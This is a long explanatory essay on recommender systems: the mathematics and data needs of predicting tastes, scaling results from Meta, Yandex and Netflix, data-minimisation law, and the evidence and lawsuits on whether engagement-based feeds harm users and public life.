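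With 1 million users, 100,000 items and 50 factors, there are about 55 million unknowns. Each rating can determine at most one of them, so the system needs at least 55 ratings per user on average, far fewer than the 100,000 it would need if tastes had no pattern. But if tastes are detailed enough to require 200 factors, the minimum rises to about 220 ratings per user.

Adding users hardly lowers the number of ratings each one must supply. Of the 55 ratings, 50 are needed to estimate the user's own factors, and five are the user's share of the ratings needed to describe the items. With 10 million users, that share would fall to half a rating, but each user would still have to supply the other 50.

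A new user has supplied no data, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Even after ten ratings, countless combinations of 50 factors would fit those ratings equally well, so the system has to rely on what most people like, or perhaps on predictions trained on other users' survey answers. New items have the same problem. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, write that making Netflix's model larger can't solve it for new titles. Their model also uses descriptions of each title, including notes by human editors. During training, they sometimes hide what the model has learned from viewers' behaviour towards a title, so that it learns to work from the description alone.

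### From a minimum to a guarantee

Counting unknowns gives the minimum number of ratings a system needs, but that many may not be enough. Mathematicians have studied this question as matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table from a small part of it. The method they analysed most picks the simplest table that agrees with the known ratings, using a measure of simplicity related to the number of factors.

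*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) proved that this method usually recovers every missing cell exactly if the table has few factors and the known cells are a large enough random sample. Candès and Tao's *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) then showed that no method can do this with much less data. Any method needs on the order of n × r × log(n) ratings for a table with n rows, n columns and r factors.

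The logarithm is there because a random sample is uneven. If a million users received a million ratings at random, over a third of them would get none. Reaching the point where hardly anyone is left out takes about 14 ratings per user on average. A factor of 14 would turn the 50 or so ratings per user into about 700, although the theorem gives only the requirement's growth rate, not its exact size. *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (Recht, 2009) gives a short proof of a guarantee that requires even more ratings, because it multiplies the number of unknowns by the square of a logarithm.

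Real feeds don't meet the conditions of these theorems. People choose what to watch from what the platform shows them, so the known cells are far from random, and the same person may rate the same film differently a month later. But a feed only has to find a few dozen good items, not recover every cell exactly, and a rough idea of someone's taste is often enough for that.

The Netflix Prize offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict Netflix customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than the company's own software. A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won in 2009 with an improvement of 10.06%. Netflix had released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers. That is an average of 209 ratings per customer, but it fills only 1.2% of the table of customers and films. A model with 50 factors would have about four ratings for every unknown. With 200 factors, it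 would have about one, leaving no extra ratings to correct for noise. The contestants all had the same ratings, so the winners' improvement came entirely from better methods.

### What platforms gain from more data

Since then, companies have found that they can keep improving predictions by adding data and computing power together. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from Meta that reads a user's past actions in order and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. In a live test, the model raised the platform's main engagement measure by 12.4%.

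Zhai and colleagues also measured how often the item a user engaged with was among the model's top 100 candidates. As they increased the computing power C by using larger models and longer histories, this hit rate followed a simple formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

hit rate = 0.15 + 0.0195 × ln(C)

Every doubling of computing power adds about 1.4 percentage points to the hit rate. A hundredfold increase, from 1,000 to 100,000 of the paper's units, raises it from about 28% to 37%. Meta's older models levelled off, so a formula in which the hit rate keeps rising was good news for the company. But each doubling requires twice as much additional computing power as the one before, for the same gain.

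Yandex found a similar pattern when it varied how much of each listener's history its music recommender could use. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) reports how much each version improved the existing system's accuracy at predicting which of two tracks a listener would respond to better.

| Past events the model could use | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 512 | 1.01% |
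| 2,048 | 2.32% |
| 8,192 | 2.77% |

The first fourfold increase added 1.31 percentage points and the second added 0.45. In the final stage of training, a year of listeners' reactions to recommendations gave a gain of 2.32%, compared with 0.63% for a single week. Making the model about 300 times larger, to a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), raised the gain from 1.35% to 2.66%. When Yandex released a mid-sized version that used 8,192 past events, listening time rose by 2.26%.

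In *SORT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the same three ways of improving a ranking model at the shopping site AliExpress. More data helped most, followed by longer histories and then larger models. Because a shop has only as much data as its customers produce, they got "more data" by training on the same records up to three times and adding records from other parts of the site. A better method can also make up for having less data. In a live test, the new model raised orders by 7.47%, even though it had learned from only three months of data and the system it replaced had learned from over a year.

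The gains from more data look weaker on public datasets. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems*, Abdou (2026) trained ten versions of standard algorithms on samples of 100,000 to 100 million interactions from 11 datasets. The largest sample gave the best result for about three-quarters of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, and Abdou found no general point at which accuracy stopped improving. But about a quarter of the combinations had stopped improving or were getting worse at the largest sample sizes. Data from the music site Last.fm showed no convincing gain at any size. Abdou's summary also rescales each combination between its own worst and best results, so a tiny improvement looks the same as a large one.

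### Where the returns run out

Published formulas for these returns all show shrinking gains. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) tested more than 40 changes to recommendation models. With every change, the error followed a power law as the model and its training data grew together, so each doubling cut the error by the same percentage. If each doubling cut the error by 10%, ten doublings would make the system about a thousand times larger and remove 65% of the error. The first doubling would remove 10% of the original error, and the tenth would remove about 4%.

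The accuracy of Netflix's predictions also has limits. Xu and colleagues enlarged their model from 2 million to a billion parameters and scored it on how near the top it ranked the titles that people went on to watch, where 1 is perfect. The scores for short-term engagement were approaching a limit of about 0.60. The scores for long-term taste were approaching a limit of only 0.31, but were still some way below it. Long-term taste is probably closer to what a user would call relevant. It was the hardest to predict, and the one for which a larger model still helped considerably.

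Some platforms drop old data from training. *Data Efficiency for Large Recommendation Models* (2024) reports that adding older training data "eventually yields diminishing accuracy returns", so engineers regularly move the starting date forward. In *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026), the researchers had so little original behavioural data that they repeated it six or seven times. Models with more than 4 billion parameters learned no more from this data about which items appeal to the same people.

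Even a platform that discards old data needs a steady supply of new data. Xu and colleagues tested how accuracy changes when an app reuses predictions instead of updating them. Predictions of short-term engagement were 31% less accurate after 24 hours and 41% less accurate after 48 hours, while predictions of long-term taste lost at most 4% of their accuracy. Much of the demand for constant tracking therefore comes from trying to predict short-term behavior, and a service that aimed only to predict lasting tastes could update its records less often.

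Companies keep paying for small gains because they have so many users. Zhai and colleagues used a measure of error that was about 0.5 for their main engagement task. They treat a drop of 0.001 in this measure as significant and say it generally improves the main business metrics by half a per cent.

### More clicks, few judgements

Almost all of this evidence is about predicting behaviour. Meta counted engagement, Yandex counted listening and likes, and AliExpress counted orders. *GEMs* (2026) compared a version using longer histories with one limited to each user's latest 256 interactions. It concludes that its method "enhances user watching time, thereby improving user experience." More watching time doesn't necessarily mean a better experience, since people regret some of what they watch.

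More data can make a prediction of behaviour very precise without making it a better guide to the user's judgement. Suppose a man finishes 80% of the videos he sees of strangers quarrelling, but would call only 30% of them worth his time. After the platform has shown him ten, its estimate of his completion rate will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. After 1,000, it will typically be off by about 1. But even an estimate of exactly 80% would be 50 points too high as a measure of how many he found worthwhile.

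Collecting a user's judgements directly would take a long time. If a user watches 200 videos a day and answers one survey question a month, the platform records about 6,000 viewings for every answer. If the platform models taste with 50 factors, it would need at least 50 answers to describe the user's taste fully. Collecting them would take more than four years, while 50 viewings would take less than a day. Platforms can ask more often, but people tire of questions, and those who keep answering may not be typical users.

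This imbalance biases the system toward behaviour. Another month of this man's data adds about 6,000 viewings but only one judgement, so predictions of his behaviour stay far more precise than predictions of his judgements. Engineers therefore have a defensible reason to rely on behaviour when they rank items.

The bias is smaller where behaviour and judgement agree, as they often do. In Yandex's live test, the chance that a listener would like a recommended track rose by 6.37%, more than listening time did. A platform can also use a modest number of survey answers to work out what behaviour means, as Meta did on Facebook Reels, so it doesn't need to learn every user's judgements from scratch. The behavioural data then becomes more useful for predicting judgements. Whether a platform does this depends on what the company wants to predict, not on how many logs it collects.

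### How much of the record is necessary?

A record of everything someone has watched can reveal their identity as well as their taste in films. Researchers have identified people in supposedly anonymous film data by matching their ratings with public ones. An unusual combination of films makes a person easier to recognise, but a recommender needs that same information to serve an unusual taste.

The data minimisation principle in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, note that "improving user experience" is generally too vague to be such a purpose. They therefore define necessity by accuracy, so that a company may keep data if its recommendations would become noticeably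 worse without it.

They tested the idea on about 2,500 users of MovieLens, a site where people rate films. The system had all the ratings of 70% of the users. For the other 30%, it saw some of each person's ratings and had to predict the rest. With a factor-based algorithm, the typical error was 0.82 stars when the system could use everything available. The error rose only to 0.83 with 15 randomly chosen ratings per person, which left out 79% of these users' data, and to 0.88 with one rating per person, which left out 99%.

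That is far fewer ratings than the calculation with 50 factors would suggest, but a system could do quite well by predicting a film's average, because 61% of all ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4 on a scale from half a star to five. The top-ten lists were as good with one rating as with all of them, which suggests that the individual ratings had added little. When the researchers removed the part of the algorithm that captures general averages, withholding data did more damage.

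Some individuals also had large losses that don't show in the average. The system still had full records for most users, so the experiment shows that some people can keep their data private if many others don't.

Which ratings the system used also affected its accuracy. With only one favourite film from each person, its typical error was 0.89 stars. With 15 favourites, the error rose to 1.00, probably because the larger sample was more lopsided and the films someone loves reveal little about what they dislike. A feed that learns mainly from what people click could have the same problem.

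In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) searched for the smallest part of each user's history that would keep the recommendations nearly as good, allowing the amount of data to vary between users. They used two datasets of film ratings and one of music listening.

| Algorithm | History needed for 98% of the original quality | History needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|
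| More accurate | 49% to 67% | 98% to 99% |
| Simpler | 16% to 49% | 88% to 100% |

With the more accurate algorithm, the last 2% of quality required between a third and a half of the data. A regulator would have to decide whether that 2% is "necessary", which would determine how much data a company could keep. On the Netflix data, the more accurate algorithm with about half of people's histories still beat the simpler one with all of them (0.375 to 0.324, where 1 is perfect). A company that claims it needs the data may therefore only need a better algorithm.

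The method has limited practical benefit for privacy because it needs the whole history to find out which parts it can drop. It could help a company decide what to delete, but only after the company has collected everything. On the Netflix data, it ran the recommender more than 6,000 times per user. Leysen and colleagues also left the training data untouched. Both studies define quality by how well a system predicts ratings or behaviour, so if a company's stated purpose were to predict watch time, a lot of tracking could pass as necessary.

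### Could a written description replace the log?

A person can explain in one sentence what a recommender might need dozens of clicks to infer. For example, "slow crime dramas, no gore, nothing longer than two hours" describes several aspects of someone's taste, including things they would never watch, which would leave few traces in a log. Some products now accept such instructions.

*Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) tested whether language models could use this kind of description. The researchers collected people's descriptions of their tastes, lists of items they liked, and their ratings of recommended and randomly chosen items. When there was little other data, language models with little or no training for the task did about as well using only the descriptions as collaborative filtering did using the lists of items. Users can also read and correct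 a description, which they can't do with a list of 50 factors.

The result applies to people with little history. It doesn't show that a paragraph can be as useful as 8,000 recorded plays. A language model's knowledge of films comes from what people have written about them. Nobody has written much about a video uploaded this morning, although a model could read its transcript.

Companies that use language models in their recommenders still train them on logs. *PLUM* (2025) adapts Google's Gemini models to recommend YouTube videos, and its tests of model size used seven days of data from the live service. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) also starts from a language model. Its engineers trained it on datasets of different sizes, the largest 20 times the smallest. More data improved its recommendations, and the engineers chose a dataset size that kept most of the improvement at a reasonable cost.

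Zhai and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of information, though they did not include written descriptions of users' tastes. The version of their model that used only the content of items included the right item among its top 100 candidates 11.6% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the version that used only people's interactions with items. But the right item was defined as the one the user went on to engage with, which favoured the version that learned from engagement. The advantage of interaction data might be smaller if users judged the results themselves.

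## Does ranking for attention harm the people who see it?

People who call attention-based ranking harmful may mean that it shows harmful items more often than another order would, that seeing those items hurts people, or that it keeps people in an app for longer than they want. Any of these can be true without the others. A teenager may see far more dieting videos than a chronological feed would show her without being hurt by them, while a man may spend more of his evening than he wanted watching harmless football clips.

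Ranking is only one of the features that hold people's attention. Infinite scroll keeps a feed from ending, autoplay starts videos the viewer hasn't chosen, and notifications bring people back to the app. An experiment in which people give up an app removes all of these at once, along with messages from friends. To measure the effect of ranking alone, an experiment has to change the order of the items and leave the rest of the app unchanged, as the chronological-feed experiments tried to do.

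### How lingering turns into recommendations

An app records the same viewing time whether a viewer is enjoying a video or unhappily comparing her body with the one on the screen. Suppose a girl who has begun to worry about her weight watches dieting videos for twice as long as other videos, and her feed gives each topic a share of tomorrow's videos equal to its share of today's viewing time. If dieting videos make up 2% of her feed today, they take up 3.9% of her viewing time and therefore 3.9% of tomorrow's feed. Their share reaches 14% after three days and 40% after five. If a friend starts with the same feed but watches dieting videos for only as long as other videos, their share of her feed stays at 2%.

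Real feeds use more complicated rules, and many limit repetition. The girl may also get bored, which would slow the growth. But she never searched for dieting videos, liked one or followed anyone who makes them, and nobody at the platform decided to promote them to her. If she looks longer because the subject troubles her, the feed shows her more of them, even if she would call them the least worthwhile part of her evening.

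The European Commission enforces the European Union's rules for large platforms. In a case against TikTok, it wrote that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss or body image, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act*, 2026).

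### Test accounts and real teenagers

Researchers have used automated accounts to look for this harm. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 of them on TikTok, each with assigned interests that it revealed only by pausing on or rewatching videos. One account lingered on sad videos, and after 36 minutes of total watch time, 93% of the videos it received were about sadness or depression.

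Amnesty International's *Driven into Darkness* (2023) added a comparison group. Its automated accounts posed as 13-year-olds, and some lingered on videos about mental health. After five to six hours, almost half the videos TikTok showed those accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as it showed to accounts that showed no interest in the subject.

The comparison is good evidence that lingering changes the feed, but these accounts view videos much more narrowly than people do. TikTok objected to the Journal's test on the grounds that real users have varied interests. This kind of audit can show how a feed responds to a particular viewing pattern, but not how many teenagers view videos that way.

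In a study that Reuters reported in October 2025, Meta's own researchers asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year whether they had felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. They then examined a sample of the posts these teenagers had seen over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5% of the posts were "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% for the others. This category included posts judging people's bodies as well as posts about disordered eating. Meta's screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts, but Meta had built them to catch posts that break its rules, and many of these posts didn't.

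The researchers cautioned that their results didn't prove Instagram had made anyone feel worse. A girl who already dislikes her body may search for fitness advice and follow fitness accounts, in which case some of the difference would also appear in a chronological feed. The researchers did find that the teenagers most likely to be vulnerable saw about three times as much of this material as the rest.

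Ranking can also protect people from abuse. Twitter has long kept a group of users on a chronological feed for comparison, and they saw "marginally abusive" tweets at a rate about 8% higher than other users did, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The ranked feed's quality filters may explain the difference. Someone who switches to a chronological feed to avoid abuse may therefore see slightly more of it.

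### Small averages and large effects

If every teenager's sample was the same size, about 4.7% of all posts in Meta's study were body-related. A manager who saw only that figure wouldn't know that the share was 10.5% for one group of teenagers.

Averages can hide harm to some users in experiments too. Suppose all users watch the same amount of upsetting video, and a new ranking formula increases the total by 1%. Everyone may be watching 1% more, or a tenth of users may be watching 10% more while the rest watch as much as before, since 0.1 × 10% = 1%. The average can even improve while the people most at risk get a worse feed. If nine users in ten watched 2% less and the tenth watched 10% more, total viewing would fall by 0.8%, and the experiment would appear to show that the new formula was better.

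A platform can reduce this risk by reporting results separately for specific groups, such as people who were already watching a lot of videos about self-harm. It has to choose the groups in advance because, among hundreds of possible groups, a few will show large changes by chance.

TikTok has "dispersion" tools, which are meant to break up long runs of similar videos. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, the company tested changes of this kind by withholding them from a control group of about 10% of its users. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, writes that this group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16. Before his death in February 2022, he had watched a long run of videos about sadness and suicide. In August 2026 US senators demanded answers from the company about his death.

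Nobody can tell from one death whether the safeguard would have prevented it. A control group can show whether it works in general, but the company would have to withhold a protection it already thinks some users may need, which is harder to justify than withholding a new font.

### What happens when toxic posts disappear

A team of four economists and technologists, including George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and Mateusz Stalinski, tested both whether unpleasant posts hold people's attention and whether people are worse off for seeing them. One of the four described the results in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The team asked 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube to install a browser extension, which hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group for six weeks in the summer of 2022. An algorithm scored each text from 0 to 1, and the extension hid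 anything that scored 0.2 or higher, meaning that at least two people in ten would probably find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

People in this group spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook, and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements there. Across the three platforms, a combined index of engagement fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. The mix of topics hardly changed, so the fall probably wasn't due to people seeing less about a subject such as politics. Some of the lost time went to other sites such as Reddit. The group's own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they had written.

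A platform that removed this much toxicity would therefore lose some engagement, which gives it a commercial reason not to. The experiment doesn't measure how much ranking promotes toxic posts. Throughout the six weeks, the platforms selected as many toxic posts for this group as for everyone else, and the extension hid them. The feeds of test accounts changed within hours, but those accounts were new. A feed based on years of someone's behaviour may take much longer to change.

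The fall in use also doesn't prove that people, on reflection, wanted the toxic posts. The researchers ran a separate survey experiment in which 4,120 people saw posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid for a later task that involved reading similar posts, since someone who finds the posts unpleasant should ask for more. By this measure, some toxic posts made people worse off, but the overall result was mixed.

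The extra clicks don't show that people benefited. Rude posts don't necessarily hurt the people who read them, since some readers enjoy a sharp put-down of a politician they dislike. The price people ask for an unpleasant task is also a poor measure of their mental health.

### Do people stay longer than they want to?

The model of divided preferences, in which an impulsive self keeps scrolling when the reflective self wants to stop, predicts that people would use an app less if they could set binding limits in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested this in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who used Android phones. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

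Researchers paid some participants to use these apps less for about three weeks, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps less than the other participants did, by 19 minutes a day over the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day over the next three. This slow return suggests that people use the apps partly out of habit, because use should have gone straight back up if it depended only on what they wanted that day.

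Other participants got a tool for setting their own daily limits but weren't paid to use less. They cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People who always stopped scrolling when they meant to would have little reason to set a limit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

This is the best available evidence that a good deal of use is unwanted, but the 31% depends on a model that treats people's advance plans as their real preferences. Someone who sets a 30-minute limit on Sunday and ignores it on Wednesday after an awful day at work may think Wednesday's choice was the right one. The estimate also covers everything that makes an app hard to put down, including notifications, infinite scroll and habit.

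No one knows how much of the unwanted time is due to ranking. When Facebook gave people a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20%, or 12 minutes in every hour. If 31% of that hour is unwanted, that is about 19 minutes. The 12 minutes that ranking adds might all be among those 19, or people might be glad to have spent them all because the ranked feed is better. Researchers could find out by giving everyone in an experiment a tool for limiting their time and randomly assigning each person a ranked or a chronological feed. If ranking added mostly unwanted minutes, people with the ranked feed would use the tool to cut more of their time than people with the chronological one.

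### Well-being

The largest experiments on well-being have asked people to leave a platform altogether. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Allcott and colleagues, covers about 35,000 users in the weeks before the 2020 US election. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the others for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users.

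Those effects are small on average. An exploratory analysis suggests that people over 35 accounted for most of the Facebook effect and women under 25 for most of the Instagram effect. An average of 0.06 could also result from an improvement of 0.6, which would be large, in one user in ten and no change in the rest. But participants knew they had left, so they may have reported feeling better partly because they expected to. Leaving Facebook may also help more than usual in the weeks before a bitter election.

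Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe a similar internal study at Meta. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta buried the result, while Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed.

*The Effects of Social Media Abstinence on Affective Well-being and Life Satisfaction* (Lemahieu et al., 2025) pooled ten studies with 4,674 participants and found no significant effect of giving up social media on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. Most of the studies were small, so this result is compatible with an effect as small as the one in the Facebook experiment.

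None of this research isolates ranking. On that question, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that changes to ranking can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but that they seldom change well-being by enough for a typical experiment to detect. How much such a null result means depends on the number of people who answer the survey. With two equal groups, the smallest effect that a test has a good chance (80%) of detecting is roughly:

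smallest detectable effect = 4 ÷ √(people per group)

With 1,000 people per group, the smallest effect a test can reliably detect is about 0.13 standard deviations, twice the benefit of the longer break from Facebook. A change in ranking presumably does less than leaving the platform, so a test of that size would probably miss its effect. Detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about 40,000 people per group, and even then an effect confined to a small minority would be easy to miss. The evidence is hard to reconcile with ranking badly damaging the average adult's well-being, but we can infer much less from it about the effect on a 14-year-old with an eating disorder.

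### The American trials and settlement

US courts have begun to rule on harm to young users. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. A verdict against Meta in New Mexico had come the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge has since refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

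The New Mexico jury decided that Meta knew it was damaging the mental health of children, and that it had hidden information about the sexual exploitation of minors on its apps. It imposed $375 million in penalties. In August, after a second phase of the trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and compared the psychological harm to pollution from a factory. He also ordered warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) for users under 18. The measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta said it would appeal.

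In another group of cases, states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding the danger. At a federal trial in Oakland, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company put profit before safety, while Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record. On August 26, about a week into the trial, state attorneys general announced that Meta had agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) adds that the deal also covers the District of Columbia and some US territories. The settlement came before the jury reached a verdict, so the states' claims remain allegations.

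Under the proposed settlement, Meta would cap children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, add pauses, and stop push notifications during school hours. It would also restrict harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm, and limit features such as "like" counts. Only the content restrictions directly concern what the feed recommends, and Meta could keep most of the other promises without changing how it ranks posts.

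Jury selection began on October 28 in a second Los Angeles trial, this time against Meta and Snap (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that features such as endless scrolling kept them hooked and harmed their mental health (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). Plaintiffs in these cases tend to challenge an app's design partly because American law shields platforms from most claims over what their users post.

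The verdicts are weak evidence about ranking in particular, because a jury considers a whole product and decides whether the evidence meets a legal standard. Jurors in Los Angeles could conclude that two apps harmed one woman without working out how much of the harm came from the order of the videos, and their verdict doesn't indicate how many other users have had the same experience.

### The European Commission's cases

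The European Commission has moved closer to addressing ranking directly, but its findings so far are preliminary, so the companies can still examine the evidence and reply before any decision. The findings all concern the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

In a preliminary finding in February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's combination of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It suggested that constantly supplying new videos could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). It also found that TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required too much time and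 skill from parents (SCL, *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026).

The case that the European Commission announced on November 6 covers only recommendations, and officials told reporters that they had kept it separate from endless scrolling and notifications. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* argues that the feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The officials believed this was the first time any regulator had acted against a large platform's engagement-based recommender system.

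Investigators obtained internal documents from TikTok and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. Martin reports that they chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One such video is harmless to most people, but the Commission objects to users receiving hundreds of them. It found that TikTok's dispersion tools don't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, but this also makes the findings hard for outsiders to check. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

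The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. If it confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. The KIDS Act, a bill the Commission proposed in September, would ban platforms from recommending content to children based only on engagement signals.

In its risk report for 2025, TikTok concedes part of the Commission's argument by acknowledging that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even when every video complies with the rules. But Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok rated this risk together with extended use, dangerous challenges and social comparison, as one broad category. It rated the category "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

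TikTok supports the lower rating partly by citing how many videos about self-harm and dangerous challenges it removed for breaking its rules. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so, as Isola observes, the removals can't show whether someone who has just watched four allowed videos on the same theme will get a fifth.

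## Does ranking for attention harm public life?

Ranking could also harm people who never open the app, for example by making voters more hostile to each other or by rewarding politicians who insult their opponents. This harm is harder to study than harm to a viewer, because a researcher can change one person's feed and see how that person responds, but can't rerun an election with a different algorithm.

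### What people react to

If people react more to poor journalism than to good journalism, a feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions will tend to favour poor journalism. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) tested whether they do, using nearly 11 million posts with links to news sites. The posts came from seven platforms, including X, Bluesky, Truth Social and LinkedIn, and most dated from January 2024. The researchers scored each site's quality from 0 to 1 by combining ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate news sites in much the same way, so the scores are less likely to reflect the experts' politics.

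The researchers compared each user's posts with other posts by the same user, because people who share dubious links may have more followers than people who share good ones. A user's links to the lowest-quality sites, such as Infowars, got about 7% more likes and reshares than their links to the highest-quality sites, such as Reuters.

The pattern appeared on all seven platforms. It was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking can't be the whole cause. Mosleh and colleagues suspect that people are drawn to novel, negative or moralising stories. Much of the difference seems to come from weak reactions to large, respected outlets such as the New York Times, rather than unusual enthusiasm for bad ones. People also posted far more links to good sites than to bad ones, so good sites got more engagement in total.

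The researchers had data on views only for X. Low quality was also associated with more views there, but only about a fifth as strongly as with engagement, so 7% more engagement doesn't mean 7% more readers. X's algorithm may have held back some low-quality posts, or the people who reshared them may have had few followers. The study also leaves out Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and it rates whole sites, so an accurate article on a low-quality site counts as low-quality.

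Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, reported that users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people, and that this alarmed some employees. This doesn't prove that ranking gave those posts their reach, since users also share posts. Some users may also have judged the event a post described instead of the post itself. For example, they might have called a sober, widely seen report of an earthquake "bad for the world" because the earthquake was bad.

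### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Until 2018, Facebook's product managers aimed to help people find relevant content. That January, Mark Zuckerberg told them to help people interact more with friends and family instead. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe what followed.

Zuckerberg publicly justified the change on grounds of well-being, citing research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other. He expected time on Facebook to fall. Staff also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, people were writing fewer original posts, and some in the company feared that users would eventually leave.

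Facebook assigned points to "meaningful social interactions" and arranged the feed to encourage as many of them as possible. A like was worth one point. A reaction such as "love" or "angry" was worth five, as was a reshare without added text. A significant comment was worth 30 points according to Hagey and Horwitz, while CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* puts comments at 15 points, or 30 if they included a photo, video or link. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

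A BuzzFeed post listing things that white people supposedly say got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The ranking formula gave insulting comments the same value as kind ones. Even at 15 points per comment and 5 per share, before any multipliers, the post earned 305,000 points, the same as 305,000 likes.

The change achieved most of what Facebook wanted. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 showed the number of daily users had mostly improved. People also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down. A company that relied mainly on return visits to judge value would have missed these complaints.

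Facebook's data scientists blamed much of the trouble on reshares, writing that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". One Polish party's social media team told the company that, by its estimate, the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said that in the end "you use what works", and they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

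The parties had a motive to blame Facebook for their own tone. BuzzFeed's chief executive, who complained that the algorithm rewarded divisive posts, also had a motive to blame Facebook, because the site had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. One outside measure of the change is also hard to interpret. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence, which could have caused a rise by themselves. The parties' accounts are more persuasive, because parties in several countries described the same incentive and admitted to acting on it.

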